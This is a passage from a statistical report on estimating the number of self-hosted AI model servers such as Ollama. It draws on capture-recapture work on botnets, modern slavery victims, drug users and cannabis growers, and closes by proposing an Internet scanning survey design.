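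| Situation | Addresses per server | Servers behind 1,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Always on, new address every day | 294 | 3 |
| Always on, new address every week | 43 | 23 |
| Always on, new address every 60 days | 5.9 | 170 |
| Always on, new address every day, weekly scans | 42 | 24 |
| Each server exists for one day | 1 | 1,000 |

The fourth row shows why the conversion fails when scans are infrequent. A weekly scan records only one in seven of the daily addresses, so each server contributes about 42. CARDCount would still use 294 addresses per server and estimate three servers instead of 24. Scans at random hours of every day would avoid most of this error, but scans several days apart would not.

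Short-lived servers cause a larger error. If a thousand people each try Ollama for a day and then delete it, the data may contain a thousand addresses that each appear once. A few permanent home servers whose addresses change daily would produce much the same data. On a network where addresses last one day, CARDCount would estimate three servers in both cases. Böck and colleagues describe the same problem with seven bots that each exist for one day of a week, which their method would count as one bot present all week.

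About 56 per cent of SentinelLABS's hosts, or 98,000, were on fixed-line telecom networks. These could be about 330 permanent servers whose addresses changed daily, 16,700 whose addresses changed every 60 days, or 98,000 servers that each appeared briefly at one address. To narrow this range enough, the analyst has to know how long the servers lasted as well as how long providers keep a customer on the same address.

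### What carries over to AI servers

A count that takes less than an hour largely avoids the problem of changing addresses, as Torpig's 1.3 per cent difference shows. So a fast scan of one port can give a reasonable count of the addresses where AI servers are reachable at that moment. But capture-recapture needs at least two scans, and addresses may change between them.

The RIPE Atlas data give some idea of the size of this error. In one day the devices had 14 per cent more addresses than there were devices, so at most about 14 per cent of them changed address. If 14 per cent of home AI servers had a new address by the next day's scan, the two-scan estimate for home servers would be about 16 per cent too high (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16), compared with 2 per cent from a day's turnover of servers. If the scans were five hours apart and address changes were spread evenly over the day, only about 3 per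 cent of these servers would have a new address.

Identifiers could reduce the error further. The times at which an Ollama server's models were last modified could serve the same purpose as Torpig's hard-disk identifier. As in the Torpig researchers' check, if two replies have the same model times but come from different versions of Ollama or from distant countries, the analyst should look more closely before treating them as one server. Identifiers are not always more stable than addresses, though. Hajime's identifiers often changed when a device restarted, so Böck and colleagues could not use them as a true count.

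Researchers could also use servers with stable identifiers to estimate how long servers keep their addresses. Böck and colleagues did this with bots that appeared at three addresses in succession. A bot must have held the second address for at least the time between its first and last sightings there, and at most the time between its last sighting at the first address and its first sighting at the third. They dropped cases in which these bounds differed by more than 12 hours, so a survey of AI servers would need several scans a day to be equally strict.

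Such a sample contains too many short durations, because a machine must change address at least twice to be included. To reduce this bias, the researchers used only durations that began in the first half of the study and lasted no longer than half the study. A 60-day survey of AI deployments could therefore measure only durations of up to 30 days.

Weaver's method is harder to apply to AI deployments. Conficker-C machines all ran the same code and sent messages at a rate researchers could measure in a laboratory. A model server only answers requests, and researchers can't tell from its replies how many similar servers a scan has missed.

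This difference in who starts the contact mainly affects coverage. Torpig's bots contacted the researchers' server from behind home routers and company firewalls, so the researchers saw almost every active bot. Conficker bots kept making contact after the criminals had abandoned them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders took over the addresses that the bots contacted. A scanner looking for model servers, by contrast, has to start the contact itself, and the server's network may block it.

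Refusals are unlikely to be random. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) studied websites that block automated browsers, another kind of "bot". It found that research crawlers systematically lose sites depending on which delivery network serves those sites, and that researchers neither measure nor report the loss. Networks that host AI servers may also block scanners systematically.

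Shared addresses also affect counts of bots and model servers differently. Two bots in one home can both connect out through the router, and they appear as one address. Two model servers in one home receive outside requests only if the router forwards a separate port to each. A scan of all ports can then tell them apart, but it finds neither if the router forwards no ports.

Of the 182,914 machines infected with Torpig, 79 per cent were behind a shared address, a proxy or a firewall. Researchers who could only probe from outside would have missed most of these. Repeated scans might have found the other machines, about 38,000, so consistently that a capture-recapture estimate came close to that number instead of the total.

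## Counting hidden human populations

Victims of trafficking, people who inject drugs and cannabis growers all have reasons to stay out of official records, but researchers have used police and public service records to estimate the size of these groups. Like most lists of exposed servers, those records were not designed as samples of a population.

### Five lists of modern slavery victims

In 2014 the UK government was preparing a law on modern slavery, which includes forced labour, sexual exploitation and human trafficking. The National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims from the previous year. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used multiple systems estimation to work out how many others there might be (*Modern Slavery*, 2014).

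The data came from six kinds of organisation. Silverman combined the police and the National Crime Agency because they were so similar, which left five lists.

| List | People | On no other list |
|---|---|---|
| Police and National Crime Agency | 1,169 | 995 |
| Government bodies, such as the Border Force | 807 | 695 |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 567 | 463 |
| General public | 336 | 316 |
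| Local authorities | 94 | 54 |

Only 221 people, or 8.1 per cent, were on more than one list. The two-list formula gives very different totals for different pairs of lists:

| Pair of lists | People on both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and NGOs | 18 | 3,000 |
| Local authorities and police | 21 | 5,200 |
| NGOs and police | 68 | 9,700 |
| Police and government bodies | 81 | 11,600 |
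| NGOs and government bodies | 25 | 18,300 |
| General public and police | 11 | 35,700 |
| General public and NGOs | 1 | 190,500 |

These pairs cannot all be independent. Silverman suggested several reasons. Local authorities refer people to NGOs and the police, which increases the overlap. Reports from the public often lack the details that would link them to another record, and some NGOs are reluctant to share information with the government.

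Silverman therefore used a log-linear model, which can allow for dependence between lists. Silverman started with a model that treated all the lists as independent, then added a dependence term for one pair of lists at a time while this improved the fit enough. The final model had terms for six of the ten possible pairs. The odds ratio was 4.6 between local authorities and NGOs, and only 0.05 between NGOs and the general public.

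The model gave an estimate of about 8,570 unseen victims and a total of 11,313, with a 95 per cent interval from 9,918 to 13,046. The government published the range as 10,000 to 13,000. Silverman called the findings tentative and warned that missed matches between lists might have made the estimate slightly too high.

The result changed little when Silverman kept all six lists or left out the general public. Bales, Hesketh and Silverman (2015) published six versions of the analysis in *Modern slavery in the UK*, all with estimates between 10,900 and 11,500, so the estimate did not depend much on how they grouped the lists. But they chose the model in the same way each time, and critics soon objected to that choice.

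### How the choice of model affected the estimate

In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019), Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues argued that Silverman's interval was far too narrow. Silverman had used the same data first to decide which lists depended on each other and then to estimate the total, but the interval did not account for the risk that the first step had picked the wrong model. When they kept the terms for all ten pairs of lists, the estimate was almost the same, at 11,233, but the interval ran from 6,155 to 20,761.

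They then simulated 10,000 sets of lists that resembled the real ones, from a population with 8,432 unseen victims.

| Model | Average estimate of unseen victims | Intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pairs | 8,807 | 94.4% |
| Pairs selected from the data | 12,193 | 39.1% |

Even with all ten pairs, the average estimate was 4 per cent too high. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025) warn in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation* that such bias can be substantial in small samples or small populations. Chapman's correction addresses this bias only when there are two lists.

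The other objection was that Silverman assumed no interactions among three or more lists. Whitehead and colleagues started with all two-way and three-way interaction terms and removed the least useful ones. Their estimate was only 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485, which does not overlap Silverman's.

Two common statistical criteria, AIC and BIC, rank the models differently, so they do not settle which is better. A closer fit lowers both scores and extra terms raise them, and lower scores are better. Whitehead and colleagues' model has the lower AIC (123.6 against 127.6), but Silverman's has the lower BIC (198.6 against 224.2) because BIC penalises extra terms more heavily.

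Keeping every two-way and three-way term gave an even lower estimate of 648 unseen victims, with an interval from 7 to 61,629. The authorities would then have known about four-fifths of all victims, which is hard to believe of such a hidden crime, but the lists alone are not enough to rule it out. Silverman later confirmed in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that a few of the possible models give quite different totals, and that another way of choosing a model could lead to one of those.

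Bales and five other researchers defended the method in a letter to the journal, which Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020) describe and answer in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”*. Bales and colleagues wrote that the method was widely accepted and that the criticism would disqualify statistical modelling in general. Silverman's procedure had left out four pairs of lists, and they thought the simulation should have treated these pairs as independent.

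Whitehead and colleagues replied that the procedure should work whether or not those pairs are independent. On wide acceptance, they pointed out that medical statisticians had used a similar two-step procedure in drug trials for more than twenty years. Calculations published in 1989 then showed that the drug-trial procedure's 95 per cent intervals could contain the true value as little as 56 per cent of the time.

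The defenders were right that the 39.1 per cent figure depends on the simulated population. But two of the method's supporters found a similar problem in their own work. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) reports a simulation in which uncorrected intervals contained the true number only 61.4 per cent of the time.

Chan and colleagues resampled the data many times and chose a model afresh each time, so that the interval reflects uncertainty about the model. In a test on 500 simulated data sets, 90 per cent of these intervals contained the true number. The interval for the UK widened to between 9,300 and 14,300. This correction still assumes no three-way interactions.

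Their method also handles pairs of lists that have nobody in common, such as those of local authorities and the general public. It can fit a model in which nobody could be on both lists. However, the lack of overlap may be due to chance. In Silverman's model the expected overlap is about two people, so an overlap of zero would occur about one time in nine.

### Testing the method on one list at a time

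Nobody knows the true number of victims, so Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested the method on smaller groups of known size. They used data from the UK, the Netherlands, Australia, New Orleans and the western United States. In most of these places, few people were on more than one list; in New Orleans, only 12 of 185 were.

Binette and Steorts treated each list in turn as a complete population. The UK's local authorities, for example, had recorded 94 people, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. Binette and Steorts estimated that known total from the overlaps among the other lists, although only three of the 40 people were on two or more of them. They repeated this for 11 lists and compared four methods. The typical errors below are converted from their average logarithmic errors, which exclude one list with no overlaps to use.

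| Method | Typical error | Intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' method | −16% | 90% |
| Assuming all lists are independent | −25% | 88% |
| Averaging over many models of dependence | −29% | 80% |
| Hidden groups with different capture probabilities | −41% | 60% |

Binette and Steorts found these results highly encouraging, but acknowledged that the test was easier than the real task. Everyone in the test was already known to at least one organisation, so it left out the most hidden victims. The simple independence model did about as well as the others, but this is weak evidence that the lists were independent, because the data can hardly show any dependence when only three people are on more than one list.

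Small changes to the settings or data also had large effects on the results. Chan and colleagues' method adds a term to the model only if it is statistically significant. With a significance threshold of 0.02, the interval for the UK was about 10,000 to 15,000, but a very slightly stricter threshold widened it to 10,000 to 30,000. Adding or removing a few cases could have a similar effect. Binette and Steorts concluded that the narrow interval appeared to be "a fluke", and they recommend publishing the results for a range of reasonable settings.

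They also derived a formula for the error that remains in very large samples. Suppose each victim has the same chance of appearing on every list, but this chance varies between victims and averages one in nine. For one plausible spread of these chances, the two-list estimate is 44 per cent too low and the three-list estimate 18 per cent too low. In another calculation, which kept the share of unseen victims at about three-quarters, six lists were hardly better than three.

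Small overlaps would be less of a problem for AI servers as a whole, but they would matter for any small group, such as servers with instructions that remove safety guardrails.

### Why nobody has repeated the UK estimate

In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) advised against using the method again, partly because the data sources had changed and the model had problems. The ONS wrote in *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) that no available method could accurately count victims in the country.

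Silverman (2020), in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, thought the original figure was likely to be conservative and agreed that repeating the exercise would probably not give a meaningful comparison. One reason was that the estimate had helped bring about the Modern Slavery Act, which had probably changed how victims appear in the data. Publishing an estimate of exposed servers could similarly change later data if it led more operators to close their ports or block scanners.

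Other methods have not resolved the uncertainty. *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review for the UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, lists five estimates between 8,300 and 136,000. The estimates use different definitions as well as methods. The highest comes from the 2018 Global Slavery Index, which extrapolated from surveys in other countries. Silverman noted that none of those countries was anything like the UK.

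Estimates from overlapping lists can also differ for the same place and year. Whitehead and colleagues cite one study that estimated 17,812 victims in the Netherlands in 2014 and another that estimated 7,840 after accounting for age, sex and type of exploitation. Their 95 per cent intervals were far apart.

Whitehead and colleagues suggested tracking only the victims whom authorities find, rather than estimating the hidden number. But that count also depends on how well authorities detect victims. The number of potential victims referred to the UK's official support system rose from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024. According to the 2025 review, the rise may reflect more victims, better identification or both. Counts of exposed servers can also change because scanners add ports or improve their detection rules.

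The 2025 review nevertheless recommends making a new estimate from overlapping lists every three years, which it calls the cheapest and least biased way to estimate modern slavery as a whole. The review comes from the University of Nottingham, where Silverman became a professor after leaving government, so its recommendation is not entirely independent. It takes the original result to mean that the true number was probably between 10,000 and 13,000, but the later work suggests that this range is too narrow.

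Since 2019 the Home Office has merged repeated referrals of the same person into one record without keeping track of which organisations made them. This prevents double-counting but removes the overlaps that capture-recapture depends on. A shared database of AI servers could have the same problem if it kept one entry per server and discarded the individual sightings. To be useful for an estimate, it would have to keep the source and time of every sighting.

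### Referrals between drug services

People who inject drugs may appear on lists kept by police, hospitals, needle exchanges and treatment centres. Khan, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size*, point out that arrests and hospital admissions are rarely random samples of this population. *Leveraging Relational Evidence* (2025), a study of methods for estimating populations at risk of overdose, adds that people tend to appear in several sources as they move through the health system.

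The problem is greater when one service refers people directly to another. Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call these people "precaptured" because the first service's referral put them on the second list.

Suppose 10,000 people in a region inject drugs. The police record 2,000 of them, 2,000 enter treatment for unrelated reasons, and 400 are on both lists. The two-list estimate is 10,000, which is correct. Now suppose the police also refer 500 of the people they record to treatment, chosen at random. Of these, 100 would have entered treatment anyway, so the treatment list grows by 400.

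| How the analyst treats the 500 referrals | Police list | Treatment list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As ordinary treatment clients | 2,000 | 2,400 | 800 | 6,000 |
| Removes them from the treatment list only | 2,000 | 1,900 | 300 | 12,667 |
| Removes them from both lists, then adds 500 to the estimate | 1,500 | 1,900 | 300 | 10,000 |

Ignoring the referrals makes the estimate 40 per cent too low. Removing the referred people from one list makes the estimate too high, because some of them would have been on that list without a referral. The third approach gives the right answer only if the treatment centre recorded who referred each client and the police chose people at random.

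A third list does not always solve the problem. Jones and colleagues showed that referrals often violate the usual assumption of no interaction among all the lists at once. Suppose a hospital also records 2,000 of the 10,000 people, independently of the other two services. The police refer a quarter of the people they record to treatment, but only if the hospital has not already seen them.

The police and treatment lists are then independent among hospital patients, with an odds ratio of 1, but the odds ratio is 2.7 among everyone else. The standard three-list model assumes the odds ratio is the same in both groups. It estimates that 1,920 people are missing from all three lists when the true number is 5,120, which gives a total of 6,800 instead of 10,000. The model fits the data perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the error from the results.

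*Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Harris and colleagues, 2016) shows how outside evidence can help. The researchers used lists from three services to estimate how many people in Bristol injected drugs. Five of the 11 models they tried fitted about equally well but gave estimates from about 2,700 to about 6,900. The models agreed much better once the researchers included only new treatment clients and left out direct referrals.

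They also compared the estimates with the number of drug-related deaths. For a given number of deaths, an estimate that is too high implies an unrealistically low death rate. This evidence helped them settle on about 2,800 people. A similar check for AI servers would need something measurable that rises with the number of servers, as the number of Conficker's messages rose with the number of infected machines.

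Some newer models describe how one list affects another. *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) presents a model in which list A can affect list B without B affecting A. The model also includes lists that end all later recording, as a register of deaths would. One of the paper's examples uses data on drug use in London, where the order in time of some lists is known. A similar model could represent a scanner whose warnings lead owners to close their servers, if the data showed when each organisation first found each server.

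Among scanners, the closest equivalent of a referral would be one organisation checking addresses from another's list. Servers found this way would look like independent finds, and the larger overlap would make the estimate too low. As with the treatment centre, the organisation would have to record where it got each address.

Another approach, from Khan and colleagues, avoids official records by interviewing people in the hidden population and asking them to describe others they know in it. Each acquaintance gets a code based on the last digits of their phone number, which records only whether each digit is odd or even and whether it is below five. Researchers can then recognise the same person in several interviews without learning the number. Some people will share a code by chance, so the estimate has to allow for false matches. In simulations, 250 to 750 interviews gave reasonable estimates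 for populations of 5,000 to 40,000.

This method could in principle include people whose servers no scan can reach, but it depends on operators knowing one another, so it would work better for members of a local hobbyist group than for companies that keep their systems private.

### Cannabis growers and repeat arrests

The studies of slavery and drug use compared several lists. *A capture–recapture model to estimate the size of criminal populations* (Bouchard, 2007) used only police arrest records to study cannabis growing in Quebec. It estimated the number of growers from how many the police had arrested once and how many they had arrested again. Bouchard then extended the model from growers to growing sites. The method is similar to using one organisation's repeated scans to estimate how many servers it has missed.

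The study used a formula that the statistician Daniel Zelterman proposed in 1988. Like Chao's bound, it uses *f*₁ and *f*₂, here the numbers of growers arrested once and twice. If arrests follow a Poisson distribution, the average number of arrests per grower is

λ = 2*f*₂ / *f*₁

A grower then has a chance of e^(−λ) of avoiding arrest altogether, so if the police arrest *n* different growers, the estimated total is

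*N* = *n* / (1 − e^(−λ))

Suppose the police arrest 950 growers once and 50 twice. Then λ is 100 / 950, or 0.105, and the chance of at least one arrest is 10 per cent. The records contain 1,000 growers, so the estimated total is about 10,000.

The calculation assumes that growers neither start nor stop during the study, and that an arrest does not change the chance of another. Both assumptions are doubtful for a crime that can lead to prison. If half of the 50 growers with a second arrest had instead stopped growing after the first, the records would show 975 growers arrested once and 25 arrested twice. The estimate would double to 20,000, even though the starting population was the same. Closed ports and changing addresses can cause the same one-inflation in server data.

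Some growers may also become more likely to be arrested again because the police keep watching them. This would make the estimate too low.

Estimating λ from only *f*₁ and *f*₂ keeps people with very many arrests from influencing it, but the formula then applies the same λ to everyone. The rabbit, taxi and AI server examples from earlier sections show when this matters. The AI server calculation again assumes that SentinelLABS saw 20,000 hosts exactly twice.

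| Population | True number | Chao's bound | Zelterman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits in a pen | 135 | 134 | 145 |
| Edinburgh taxis, new observation points daily | 420 | 407 | 416 |
| Edinburgh taxis, fixed stations | 420 | 322 | 333 |
| SentinelLABS's AI hosts over 293 days | Unknown | 274,000 | 373,000 |

The two formulas give similar results for the rabbits and taxis but differ by about 99,000 for the AI hosts. In the SentinelLABS data, Zelterman's formula gives every host a 47 per cent chance of being seen at least once, including the 23,000 hosts that appeared more than 100 times. It therefore adds about 26,000 unseen hosts to account for those 23,000, although the scans could hardly have missed hosts that were so easy to find. Chao's formula does not add these extra hosts, so it is the safer choice when some servers are online all the time.

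Estimating the number of sites from the number of growers requires another assumption, about how many people work at each site. If three people work at each site, 10,000 growers imply about 3,300 sites, but if two do, they imply 5,000. The average has to come from sites the police have found, which may be larger than the ones they missed. Using the number of servers per known operator to estimate the total number of operators would have the same problem, because an operator with a hundred servers is much easier to find than an operator with one.

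## Deployments that no scan can reach

If each scan has a 1 per cent chance of finding a server, 300 independent scans have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. More scans don't help if the chance is zero.

Internet scans can't reach a standard Ollama installation because it accepts requests only from its own computer. Even if the owner opens it to other machines in the house, outsiders normally can't reach it unless the router forwards a port. Ten scans of 10,000 exposed servers would produce the same capture histories whether another 50,000 or 5 million laptops ran Ollama privately.

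Ollama's documentation explains how to make a local server reachable through a tunnel, a service that carries requests from a public web address to a program that still listens only locally. Outsiders who know that address can then use the server, but a scan of port 11434 at the owner's own address would still find nothing.

Evidence about unreachable servers has to come from what they download and send out, or from the people who run them.

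### Official statements on the missing data

Public bodies and researchers have described this gap several times since 2025. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, notes that people can use and modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight, and that misuse remains difficult to monitor.

A year later, Tse and colleagues called monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped" and added that developers acknowledge this. They suggest indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on similar hosted models and checks on published modified versions. These can reveal kinds of misuse, but Tse and colleagues say they still leave a gap in monitoring. Developers can also build a fingerprint into a model to trace modified versions back to the original. This would help identify a model that someone had already found, but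 would not show how many copies were running.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that sites offering models for download could track the number of downloads, that companies running models for customers could track queries or users, and that both could publish regular reports on adoption. Query counts would leave out self-hosted models, because prompts to those models never reach such a company, and download counts would include them only indirectly.

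### Downloads

Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing open models, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of its downloads in the past year. Models from independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39 per cent in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022. These download shares do not measure how many copies are running.

Download totals can overstate or understate the number of deployments. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open models, explains that bots, repeated downloads and automated software tests inflate the totals, particularly for small models. For example, a team whose tests fetch a model 50 times a day adds 18,250 downloads a year without necessarily running a lasting server. But a company that downloads a model once and copies it to 1,000 servers adds only one download, and the totals miss people who use other sites, such as ModelScope.

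Researchers can remove some repeated downloads from the count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day and filter out automated downloads of old models. Outsiders can't make these corrections as precisely with the public figures. Even with the daily limit, a test that downloads a model once a day can add 365 downloads a year.

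*Learning From the Best* (2026), which examines why some Hugging Face models become popular, found much the same results after removing the models with the most downloads. This check for extreme values supports the paper's comparisons between models, but it doesn't show what share of downloads came from people.

Estimating the number of servers from downloads also requires the number of models per server. SentinelLABS found an average of three in March 2025 and four by the end of the year. Suppose there are 10 million model downloads in a year and each server holds four models. The downloads would represent 250,000 servers if 90 per cent of them were automated or repeated, and 1.25 million if 50 per cent were. Both figures include servers whose owners have since deleted everything.

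The average for exposed servers may also be too high for private ones, because strangers can add models to an open server. KIberblick reports that 1,817 of the 7,675 servers in Rapid7's November scan listed models downloaded from a bare IP address. Those downloads would not appear in Hugging Face's or Ollama's figures.

Downloads are more useful for following trends. *The ATOM Report* found that all the available usage data correlated strongly with Hugging Face downloads. But usage data can miss the same deployments as provider logs. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, criticises a study that found small models losing ground on OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to hosted models. OpenRouter has no record of models that people run themselves, and models with fewer than 15 billion parameters are designed for ordinary hardware. In SentinelLABS's data,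 the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, at 26 per cent of hosts, and smaller models were nearly as common. Usage data from hosted services are therefore weakest for the models that people most often host themselves.

### Surveys of developers

A survey can include a model on a laptop that no scanner can reach, if the owner answers. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers who use or build AI agents which tools they had used in the past year. *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports results from a survey that the research company SlashData ran with Mozilla. For *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), the investment firm Amplify Partners surveyed engineers who build AI products.

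| Survey | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 3,758 developers who use or build agents | 51.1% had used Ollama |
| SlashData and Mozilla, May 2026 | 1,494 developers adding AI to applications | 79% use open models |
| Amplify Partners, 2026 | Over 1,000 AI engineers | 45% use open-weight models |

The two 2026 surveys differ even more on the share of developers who use only open models. SlashData put it at 29 per cent, while Amplify Partners found that over 90 per cent of open-weight users also used closed models, so fewer than 5 per cent of all its respondents used only open ones. The samples probably explain much of the difference. Founders and AI engineers were the largest group in Amplify Partners' survey. SlashData's survey was global and found the highest use of open models in Greater China and East Asia, at 89 per cent each.

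Neither result measures self-hosting, because developers can also use an open model through a cloud company's service. SlashData's respondents often complained about deploying open models and managing the infrastructure, which suggests that many of them host their own. Amplify Partners' survey comes closer to measuring self-hosting, with 23 per cent of respondents having built their own system for running models and 45 per cent having bought one.

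Stack Overflow's 51 per cent measures use of Ollama itself, but it comes from only 7.7 per cent of the survey's roughly 49,000 respondents. About 1,920 people said they had used the program, which would be 3.9 per cent of all respondents if nobody else had used it. For every million developers, the two percentages imply 39,000 and 511,000 Ollama users. The true figure is probably between them, since other developers were not asked this question and are less likely to need the program.

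Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample either. They choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on the company's website, blog or email list (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Hobbyists and office workers who run models but don't program are unlikely to respond.

Using Ollama in the past year is also different from running a server today. On Windows and macOS, the program starts when the user logs in, unless the user turns this off, and it unloads an idle model after five minutes by default. Someone who tried it once in spring may still have it running in the background in winter, with no model in memory. Someone who runs it for only one hour a week has a 1 in 168 chance of running it at a random moment. Both would answer yes to Stack Overflow's question, and so would each of ten colleagues who share one server.

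### Data from cloud customers

Companies that sell cloud security software can look inside their customers' accounts, so they can detect a model server behind a firewall. However, their customers are not a random sample of cloud users and may be larger or more careful than most. These companies typically measure the percentage of customers with at least one self-hosted model, which does not show how many servers each customer runs. If 500 of 1,000 customers have at least one, the total could be 500 servers or 50,000.

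These companies also cannot see home computers. In one of SentinelLABS's classifications, 32 per cent of exposed hosts were with the largest cloud companies and another 32 per cent were on telecom and residential networks. The residential share is probably higher among unexposed servers, because a laptop can run Ollama without any network configuration, while people who rent a server usually want to reach it from elsewhere.

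### Update checks and DNS traffic

A private server may still connect to computers outside its network. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Windows and macOS, so the company could count the computers that request them. These computers start the connection from inside the home network, as Torpig's bots did, so the router does not hide them. The company says it does not see prompts when people run models locally, but it would not need them for this count.

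A count of Ollama's update checks would have errors from changing and shared IP addresses, unless the program sent a stable identifier. It would also miss any machine without an Internet connection and many Linux servers, whose owners have to rerun the installation script to update. Ollama's documentation does not give the number of update checks.

Outsiders could try to estimate the same activity from the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as ollama.com into IP addresses. A computer usually sends its question to a nearby server called a resolver, which keeps the answer for a fixed time in case someone else asks. Rajab, Monrose and colleagues (2008), in *Peeking Through the Cloud*, used these stored answers to estimate how many computers were contacting a website or a botnet's controller:

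1. They asked a resolver whether it had a stored answer for the name, without letting it look the name up. If it did, the reply also showed how long the resolver would keep it.
2. From this they calculated when the resolver had last fetched the answer. Repeated checks showed how long it took, after each answer expired, for someone to ask again.
3. The average wait gave the rate of requests from all computers using that resolver. Dividing this by the rate for one computer gave the number of computers.

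If a new request arrives on average 15 seconds after the old answer expires, computers are sending about 240 requests an hour. A typical user in the campus data requested Google's address 2.63 times an hour, so this rate implies about 90 users.

| What they counted | Number in logs | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers contacting Google from one department | 104 | 93 | −11% |
| Computers contacting CNN from the same department | 26 | 30 | +15% |
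| Members of the first botnet | 12,700 | 8,400 | −34% |
| Members of the second botnet | 10,690 | 6,350 | −41% |

The botnet estimates were much too low partly because the researchers could not check every resolver. They started with 1.6 million, but only 768,000 answered outsiders' questions correctly. Still, the method came much closer than counting the resolvers that had a stored answer, which gave only 1,700 and 1,452. Rajab and colleagues suggested placing sensors inside large networks to reach the resolvers that ignore outsiders.

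Applying the same method to Ollama would require knowing how often each computer looks up the relevant domain name. Suppose the computers behind one resolver look it up 576 times a day in total. There are 576 computers if each looks it up once a day, but only 144 if each does so four times a day. A laboratory test could measure the program's usual behaviour, but not how often owners restart their computers. People who only visit Ollama's website could also trigger these lookups.

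Another drawback of cache probing for capture-recapture is that it produces only a total for each resolver, not a list of computers, so an analyst cannot match its results with those from a scan.

### Scaling up from the exposed share

The size of the unreachable population would be easier to estimate if a survey measured what share of self-hosted servers is exposed. It would have to be a probability survey, in which every operator has a known chance of selection. The calculation is then simple:

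all servers = exposed servers / exposed share

The table applies this to Rapid7's one-day count and SentinelLABS's running total.

| Exposed share | From 7,675 servers on one day | From 175,108 hosts over 293 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 767,500 | 17.5 million |
| 2% | 383,750 | 8.8 million |
| 5% | 153,500 | 3.5 million |
| 10% | 76,750 | 1.8 million |

The figures in each column vary by a factor of ten, and the highest figure in the table is over 200 times the lowest. If scans missed 30 per cent of the exposed servers, correcting for this would raise each figure by about 43 per cent, which is small in comparison.

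The survey would have to cover the same period as the count. The first column requires the share of servers exposed on the day of the scan, and the second requires the share exposed at any time in the 293 days. The second column also multiplies every error from changing addresses. At a share of 1 per cent, one home server that appeared under a new address on each of the 293 days would account for 29,300 servers in the total. Ten decoys counted as real servers would add 1,000.

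Small shares are also hard to measure. If 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen operators have an exposed server, the 95 per cent interval for the share is about 8.3 to 12.0 per cent, and Rapid7's count implies a total of 64,000 to 93,000 servers. If only ten do, the interval is about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, and the total could be from 420,000 to 1.4 million.

Those intervals are valid only if operators know whether their servers are exposed, and someone who copied Ollama's Docker example may not. If 20 of the 1,000 operators surveyed have exposed servers but ten don't know it, the survey gives 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and the estimated total doubles. If instead ten have exposed servers and only 1 per cent of the other 990 wrongly answer yes, the measured share nearly doubles and the estimated total falls by almost half.

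The range of 1 to 10 per cent is only an illustration, and the true share could be lower. If 3.9 per cent of 10 million developers use Ollama, there are 390,000 users, and Rapid7's 7,675 servers equal about 2 per cent of the number of users. If 51 per cent use it, the servers equal 0.15 per cent. The comparison is rough because it counts people who used Ollama at any point in a year, but only servers that were online on one day.

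Knowing the overall share of deployments that are exposed to scans would not be enough to estimate the number of a particular kind. SentinelLABS found 201 hosts with instructions that remove safety guardrails. If 1 per cent of deployments were exposed, there would be 20,100 such hosts in total, but only if their operators expose servers as often as everyone else. The true number would be higher if people who want to hide misuse take more care to keep their servers private.

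## A survey design that could support an estimate

None of the published counts of AI servers came from a survey designed to estimate how many servers it missed, though existing tools are good enough to run one. A team could run repeated fast scans to build a long list of servers, then scan a random sample of Internet addresses more thoroughly to estimate what share of all servers the list includes. This design is for Ollama, because other server programs would need their own ports and recognition rules.

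### The target and the schedule

The team should first define what it is counting. An Ollama server could count if, at any point in a named 24-hour period, it accepts connections from the public IPv4 Internet and returns a model list with at least one locally stored model. Each combination of address and port would count once, unless the model lists show that two combinations are the same server. This definition leaves out decoys, local-only laptops, relays to cloud models, and servers reachable only through IPv6 or a tunnel.

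The fast scans could cover the default port and two common alternatives. IPv4 has about 3.7 billion public addresses, so scanning three ports takes about three hours at a million probes a second. Five scans, starting five hours apart, fit into one day. The team would run the same scans from three distant locations and repeat the cluster every month, as in the robust design. Most servers keep their address for a day, so the daily totals would not need the conversion from addresses to machines that Böck and colleagues developed for longer periods.

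The team would then combine everything it found into a standing list and remove the decoys. Censys's rule of dropping hosts with more than 45 services works only if the team knows what is running on every port. Probing all 65,535 ports on 12,000 listed addresses would take 13 minutes at full speed, although spreading the probes over several hours would put less load on the machines. The team should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, because a different cut-off could change the total by thousands.

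### A random sample as the second list

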